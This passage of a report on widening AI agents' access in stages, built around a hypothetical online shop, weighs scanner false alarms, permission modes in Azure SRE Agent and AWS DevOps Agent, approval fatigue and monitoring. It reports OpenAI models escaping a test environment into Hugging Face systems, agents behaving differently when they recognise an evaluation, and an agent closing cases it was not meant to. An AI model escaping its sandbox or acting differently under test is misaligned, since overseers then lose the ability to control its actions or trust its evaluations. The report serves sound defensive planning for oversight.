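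- share of reports that are real: 18 ÷ 218 = about 8%

The scanner classifies 98% of the functions correctly, but more than nine in ten of its reports are false alarms because sound functions outnumber faulty ones by about 500 to 1. If each report takes half an hour to check, the shop spends 109 hours checking them, or about six hours per real flaw.

Measured false-alarm rates are much higher than 2%. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, could tell if single functions were vulnerable. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the safe functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 43% of the safe ones. About half of the test functions were vulnerable, so roughly 70% of its reports were correct. At the shop, the same rates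 would produce about 4,300 false reports and 18 correct ones.

The researchers work for a company that sells a competing security model, which had the lowest false-alarm rate in the test, at 9.7%. Even that rate would give the shop almost 1,000 false reports. The test also gave the models one function at a time, whereas an agent with access to the rest of the code could rule out some alarms by checking how the program uses the function. The exact rates may not apply to a current agent, but a scanner's score on a balanced test is still a poor guide to how well it will work on real code.

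Reproducing each finding automatically makes the reports much easier to check. The agent writes an input that should trigger the flaw. A separate program then runs the software on that input in a sandbox and checks for a result chosen in advance, such as an error from a tool that detects invalid memory use. If that result doesn't appear, the finding stays unconfirmed.

Suppose this step confirms 80% of the real flaws and 1% of the false ones:

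| Shop's scan (invented figures) | Real flaws reported | False reports | Share that are real | Checking time per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reproduction | 18 | 200 | 8% | 6 hours |
| With reproduction | 14 | 2 | 88% | 35 minutes |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but it can still pass a false report, for example if the input crashes a function in a way that the real program never would. Dahiya and colleagues say the fixed rules that confirm findings in their system cannot produce false positives, yet they give the system's false-positive rate as under 20%.

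However, four of the 18 real flaws are now among the unconfirmed reports. Logic flaws are especially likely to end up there because they often cause no crash to detect. Yang and colleagues validated their collection of known flaws mostly by replaying an input on versions with and without the flaw, but 48 of the 265 cases still needed human judgement. The shop could fix the confirmed flaws first and review the other reports when it has time.

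Reproducing a flaw also changes the permissions the task needs. A scan that only reads code can't break anything, but an agent that tries out flaws is running attacks and needs an isolated machine to run them on.

The results of a scan are dangerous even if the scan changes nothing, because an attacker can use the list of unpatched flaws to choose targets and the reproductions as working attacks. The shop should restrict which people and agents can read the reports, and keep the reports out of tickets and chat channels that most of the staff can see. It should also avoid finding flaws much faster than it can fix them. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* warns that identifying vulnerabilities doesn't by itself improve security.

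### Scanning live systems

"Scanning" can also mean probing a running system from outside, as an attacker would, which is usually called penetration testing. This often fails the first test for an early task. To find out whether the shop's checkout accepts a negative quantity, an agent has to submit an order with one. If the checkout accepts it, the order is real and may trigger a refund, change the stock count and email the warehouse.

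AWS sells an agent for this work, AWS Security Agent, and recommends running its penetration tests only against pre-production environments, such as staging. The agent uses mild attacks. For example, if it finds a way to send commands to a database, it retrieves the database software's version instead of deleting a table. Rate limits protect the system from overload, and customers must prove that they own a site before the agent will attack it. AWS still warns of unintended interactions with an application's business logic, like the refund in the shop example. Customers can't preview the agent's plan, but they can follow its logs and stop it.

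AWS Security Agent confirms its findings much as described above, using fixed checks where it can and otherwise repeating the steps of the attack independently. By default, it hides findings it couldn't verify. AWS gives no figures for how many false alarms remain or how many real flaws the agent hides.

A test that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a site is safe. Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications with 118 known flaws, and general-purpose models working from outside found 4% to 8% of them. With standard security tools, the models found 10% to 19%. Agents that followed a structured testing method found more than half of the flaws within each type, by the company's own measurements. AWS also says that its agent may not discover every important part of an application.

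### Drafting patches

An agent that drafts a patch needs write access to a branch but not to production. Some products separate drafting a fix from applying it. pgEdge, a database company, sells an assistant that writes the commands to fix a PostgreSQL problem and lets the administrator decide whether to apply them.

DBA-Bench shows why that decision should stay with a person for now. The agents restored the database or removed the fault in 19.6% of runs, but did so safely in only 12.4%. More than a third of the repairs that worked broke a safety rule. The best automated system made a safe repair in 17.9% of scenarios, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators.

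Newer models do better on a different test. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents out of 100 on 454 faults created in PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. The quality of the repair made up 70% of the score and the written diagnosis the other 30%. A repair that restored the original speed earned 80 out of 100 for repair quality, and one that left the work failing or at least eight times slower earned nothing. An agent that used GPT-6 Astra and could test its repairs scored 56.

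Two older designs using the same model scored about 20. They wrote a report without trying any repairs, and a separate step turned the report into a repair script. The designs differed in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of trying repairs, but it suggests that an agent limited to reading will often draft repairs that don't work. The shop can let the agent experiment on a staging copy, where it can't change anything that matters, and submit only the repair that worked.

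Even then, success has to be defined carefully, because a reviewer who checks only that the errors have stopped would accept some poor repairs. Of the GPT-6 Astra agent's unsatisfactory results, 56% were repairs that got the database running but left it more than 20% slower than before the fault.

A reviewer can quickly check a patch for a security flaw by rerunning the input that reproduced it, which should trigger the flaw before the patch and not afterwards. A test for an ordinary bug can be used the same way. If the agent writes the patch and the test together, the reviewer should run the test on the old code first, since a test that already passes there can't show that the patch fixed anything. The reviewer also has to run the product's other tests, because a patch that disabled the checkout entirely would also stop the attack.

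## How access is widened in stages

Once an agent's patches have passed review for a few months, the online shop may want to let it apply some of them itself. Government agencies advise organisations to widen access gradually, but leave each organisation to decide when an agent is ready for more.

### Official advice

In their May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Within that limit, an organisation should deploy an agent in phases, giving it more access and independence as the operators learn its weaknesses. The organisation should evaluate the agent continuously and use the results to decide whether to widen its access or, after failures, reduce it. People still decide which actions need approval, and the agent must not be able to move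 itself from low-risk to riskier work.

The agencies don't require agents to be read-only in production. They also give no number of successful tasks, trial period or failure rate that would justify the next phase. One likely reason is that they don't trust current tests enough, since results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. But a company that grants write access has accepted some failure rate, whether or not it has calculated it.

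On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to increase agents' autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature. The agency was responding to a test in which OpenAI models, trying to solve a hacking benchmark, escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It still encouraged organisations to adopt agents, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses.

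The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to a read-only rule. It advises departments to make agents "read-only by default" where possible, which still allows them to view and draft. Departments should let an agent send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. A person should confirm any action that changes a system, unless the action is demonstrably low-impact and trivial to undo.

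The guide also describes a hypothetical agent that drafts replies to the public and isn't meant to close cases. Some reply actions in the ticketing system close the case automatically, so when demand surges, the agent closes cases before people have received a full answer. The Government of Canada recommends giving such an agent a short list of permitted actions, pausing it automatically if it triggers a closure, and testing in advance how to reopen cases. A similar problem could occur at the shop if saving a draft refund also emailed the customer, so the shop has to check what else an action triggers before permitting it.

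### What banks and security teams do

US banks have recently been taking access away from agents already in use. According to Reuters, the Hugging Face incident led several banks to set up internal teams to examine their systems, and some are now separating their agents from critical systems. One source said banks were also limiting how long agents can keep working and blocking agents' access to passwords and records.

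The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, says banks are treating agents more like employees, with defined permissions and limits. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. The article mentions no read-only rule, no ban on agents changing code and no list of first tasks. It reports that all the major US banks use agents in areas such as payments and transactions, so some agents probably do more than read. The details come from unnamed sources, and nobody has published figures on whether the new limits prevent harm.

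Other organisations have described arrangements closer to the official advice. Two security leaders say in American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* that their teams at Tyson and Exeter kept AI systems read-only by default, under a policy of "no gate, no action". The bank BNY has an agent that finds vulnerabilities, writes patches and asks a human manager for approval, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*.

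In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase argued that controls on an agent should depend on what it can do, what it connects to and how much harm it could cause. Access can still be widened in stages under this approach, as long as an agent that sorts internal documents doesn't have to pass the same tests as one that moves money.

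### Permission modes in two products

In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, permissions determine which resources the agent can view or change, and a separate run mode setting determines whether it asks before making a change. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent finds that an app is short of memory. In Review mode, it proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits for an administrator to approve. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the app and reports what it did.

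Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and the agent as a whole defaults to it. But incident response plans have their own setting, which defaults to Autonomous, so an administrator who creates a production plan without changing that setting goes against Microsoft's recommendation. In 2025, Microsoft said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval.

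Review mode also requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds further controls, the agent can send emails or post messages without approval, even though nobody can reliably recall a sent email.

Customers choose between two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, Reader is for read-only diagnosis, but at either level the agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings across the customer's subscription. It could therefore silence an alert that would have revealed a mistake. A Reader agent can also ask an administrator to lend it their rights for a single operation, and one careless approval could cause serious damage.

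Amazon's counterpart, AWS DevOps Agent, stayed closer to read-only for longer. AWS has advised customers to grant it only read-only permissions. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, notes that updates to its permissions had all extended what it could read until 25 August 2026, when it gained the ability to make changes. AWS put the permissions to do so in a separate policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, which is meant for changes that an operator has approved.

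| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for diagnosis | Reader, which also allows changes to alerts and monitoring settings | Read-only roles, on AWS's advice |
| Permissions for changes | Privileged, or rights borrowed from an administrator | A separate policy |
| Approval of changes | Required in Review mode but not in Autonomous mode | AWS describes the changes as operator-approved |

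Customers of either product who want a truly read-only agent have to check its permissions, because they can't tell for certain what the agent can do from the name of a mode or level.

### A ladder of five steps

The stages below draw on the official advice, product settings, incidents and experiments described earlier. No agency has published or endorsed them in this form.

| Step | What the agent may do at the shop | Evidence for moving up | Triggers for moving down |
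|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Work on copies | Diagnose and repair faults in a staging environment with no production credentials | It solves most of a set of past incidents and doesn't try to get around its limits | Someone finds a route from staging to production |
| 2. Read production | Query a replica through a `SELECT`-only role, with no way to send data out | Its diagnoses match the causes that engineers later confirm, and it leaks nothing in hundreds of varied tests | It discloses data or looks for credentials |
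| 3. Propose changes | Draft repairs that an engineer checks and a separate program applies | The repairs still work weeks later, and engineers catch faulty proposals planted as a test | Engineers miss the planted faults, or have to undo more repairs |
| 4. Make narrow, reversible changes with approval | Restart the checkout service once an engineer agrees | It has a long clean record on that action, and engineers have rehearsed undoing it | An undo fails, or the agent tries something outside its list |
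| 5. Make bounded changes alone | Restart the checkout service up to three times a day | The worst plausible loss is within a limit set in advance | One severe failure, too many small ones, or a new model |

The agent first gets a write credential for production at step 4.

Access should be widened separately for each type of action. The shop's agent might be allowed to restart the checkout service without approval but still need approval to add a server. It might never be allowed to do more than propose deletions, because a backup won't contain the newest orders. Azure SRE Agent partly supports this approach by letting customers set the run mode for each response plan.

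Reducing an agent's access takes as much preparation as widening it. Meghji, quoted in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, argues that an off switch is of little use to a bank that hasn't defined abnormal behaviour, because nobody will know when to use it. Switching off an agent while it is processing payments can itself be an incident. Meghji recommends slowing the agent down first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and stopping it only as a last resort. The News International reports that some banks are testing backup processes for work such as fraud detection. At the shop, somebody has to be on call to restart the checkout service if the agent loses permission to do so.

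Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which a classifier, a model trained to spot harmful actions, checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The shop can calculate how many small failures in a week should trigger the withdrawal of access. If its agent takes 200 actions a day and the shop accepts one minor failure per 1,000 actions, it should expect an average of 1.4 a week. With a trigger of one failure, the agent would lose access in about three weeks out of four while performing as expected. A trigger of five would cause a false alarm about once in 70 weeks. If the failure rate tripled, this trigger would go off in about 41% of weeks, so the shop would notice after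 two or three weeks on average. That delay is acceptable when the failure is an unnecessary restart, but a single deleted table should be enough to withdraw access.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, by the 3/n rule already used for leaks. An agent with a 1% chance of failing on each independent run would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

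If the agent's true failure rate is one in 1,000 actions, it has a 74% chance of completing a 300-action trial without a failure (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). At 200 actions a day, it would then fail about once every five days. Even a properly run trial of this length will usually miss failures this rare.

To show that the agent fails less than once a year, the shop would need to see it take about three times as many actions as it takes in a year without a failure. At 200 actions a day, that is 3 × 73,000 = 219,000 actions, or three years. No shop will wait that long before letting an agent restart a server, so it has to decide how much damage each failure may do.

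The same rule shows how long a trial should be. With n clean trials, the shop can keep the plausible loss within a daily limit if

n ≥ 3 × actions per day × damage per failure ÷ acceptable loss per day

The table uses invented damage figures and an acceptable loss of $50 a day.

| Action | Damage per failure | Actions per day | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a service | $20 | 200 | 240 |
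| Issuing a refund | $200 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Deleting orders | $5,000 | 200 | 60,000 |
| Deleting orders, with a daily cap | $5,000 | 2 | 600 |

A trial of 300 runs would be enough for restarts but far too short for refunds. The cap on deletions reduces the evidence needed by 99%, because it limits how much harm the agent can do before somebody notices. Like the earlier estimate of expected loss, the formula uses average damage, so it is little help in judging the risk from attackers. An agent might also make 600 harmless deletions before one that ruins the company.

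Microsoft's simpler rule advises customers to watch the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a pattern comes up. If a fault occurs three times a week, four weeks provide only 12 approvals, and the agent's failure rate on that fault could still be as high as 22%. A fault that occurs 30 times a day provides 840 approvals, which lowers the upper bound to about 0.4%. A minimum number of occurrences would be a better rule than a number of weeks.

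### Approval by habit

These calculations assume that someone notices each failure. In Review mode, that person is an administrator who clicks Approve or Deny.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but most of those prompts are probably harmless, so an experiment provides better evidence of how carefully people check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

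The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had none of their own data at risk, so an engineer responsible for a live database might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made the classifier the default for several of its plans. But the gap is so large that accounting for these two problems probably wouldn't reverse it. The fall over a session also fits the fatigue that the Government of Canada tells departments to plan for.

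Adding the testers to the classifier would have made little difference, because they caught only six dangerous commands that it missed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%) and let the other 110 through. Step 4 of the ladder therefore can't rely mainly on the approval for safety. A careless approval would cause a minute of downtime if the agent's credential allows only a restart of the checkout service, but it could let the agent delete the shop's orders if the credential allows anything an administrator can do.

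Habitual approval also makes approvals unreliable evidence that an agent is ready for the next stage. Suppose one in ten of the agent's proposed repairs is wrong. Engineers who catch every bad proposal would approve 12 in a row only 28% of the time. Engineers who catch 13.6% of bad proposals, as the testers did, would approve 12 in a row 85% of the time, so under Microsoft's rule the agent would usually qualify for Autonomous mode. The shop should base promotion on how many repairs worked instead of how many were approved.

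People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some users presumably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so we can't conclude that they catch 39% of dangerous plans. The difference is still a reason to ask an engineer to decide once on a complete repair, with a list of its effects, instead of deciding on twenty separate commands.

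The shop can test its reviewers by planting faulty proposals that the repair program will never run. If reviewers approve most of them, the approval step isn't working, and the shop should send reviewers fewer requests or narrow the agent's permissions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment suggests that this review has to be more than one approval prompt among many.

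### Behaviour under test, and new models

Running more trials doesn't help if the agent behaves differently during them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An agent that is unusually careful when it recognises a test could pass 3,000 trials as easily as 300, and the measured failure rate would be too low for ordinary work.

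Step 3 provides better evidence because the agent proposes repairs for actual incidents, with real logs and time pressure, and engineers can compare its proposals with what eventually fixed the problem. An agent might still behave differently when it can make changes than when it only drafts them. Naresh Raheja, a former US banking regulator quoted by The News International, says that agents can show behaviour after deployment that testing didn't reveal, and that banks are therefore putting more emphasis on monitoring.

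The shop should therefore keep checking the agent at step 5. Suppose engineers inspect a random 5% of its 200 daily actions, and the agent can't tell which ones. If it fails once in 100 actions, they will find a failure after about ten days on average. If it fails once in 1,000, they will need about 100 days. Random checks can therefore reveal a large gap between test results and ordinary work much sooner than a small one.

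A model's record may not apply to its replacement. If the shop's supplier replaces the model every two months, each version takes at most 12,000 actions. Even if a version made no mistakes in that time, the shop could conclude only that its failure rate was probably below one in 4,000, or one failure every 20 days, and by then the supplier would be withdrawing it.

The shop doesn't have to start from nothing each time it changes models. It can replay past incidents to the new model on a staging copy, then have that model propose repairs for current incidents while the old one keeps working at step 5. This works only if the supplier lets customers keep the old version for a while. Limits outside the model, such as the cap of three restarts a day, remain in place.

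But a more capable model might find a way around limits that stopped the previous one. The Australian Signals Directorate says the models in the OpenAI test got out partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. The shop should therefore test its isolation as well as the quality of the new model's repairs. The Government of Canada advises departments to reassess an agent when its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. A change of model should also prompt a reassessment.

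### The case for controlled writes

Some engineers think a long read-only period solves the wrong problem. Mehta and Agarwal at Microsoft assume that every agent will eventually do the wrong thing, and conclude that engineers should restrict the agent's environment until a much larger class of actions is safe to run without supervision. People would still review irreversible, high-consequence actions.

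A read-only agent saves time only on investigating a fault. In an illustrative example from Microsoft's documentation for the product, the investigation takes five minutes, and an engineer then needs another ten to find the right page in the portal, make the change and verify that it worked.

An agent can save most of the time an engineer spends on a repair without acting alone. If it proposes the repair and the engineer takes a minute to check it, the engineer's work drops from ten minutes to one. Letting the agent act without approval saves only that last minute when an engineer is available, but much more when the engineers are asleep. This is a good reason to let it restart the checkout service alone at night, but not to let it make every kind of change.

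The case for controlled writes is stronger where reading is dangerous. An agent that can read every order and send messages could expose all the shop's customers' data, while one that can only restart a single service and see its error count has almost nothing to leak. The agent that can restart the service is clearly safer, even though the ladder puts making changes above reading production. The shop could skip step 2 for an agent that needs no sensitive data and move it from staging to supervised restarts.

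For most other work, it is hard to know which writes are safely controlled. PocketOS thought its token could only be used to manage web domains. Restarting the checkout service could interrupt customers who are paying, even though a restart sounds reversible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which restricts the agent's environment, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A read-only database role takes three commands to create. While the agent uses it, engineers can learn which changes the agent would have made and what those changes would have affected.

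If a repair is predictable enough for an agent to make alone, the shop may not need an agent for it. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider alternatives that may carry less risk. A script could restart the checkout service whenever memory use passes a limit, and text in a delivery note could not make it do anything else. Microsoft objects that scripts do the same thing regardless of context, whereas its agent might restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. That flexibility is valuable, but it makes the agent's record harder to use. If the agent has restarted the service 300 times and added capacity twice, the shop has good evidence about restarts, which a script could handle, but almost none about the decision it needs the agent to make.
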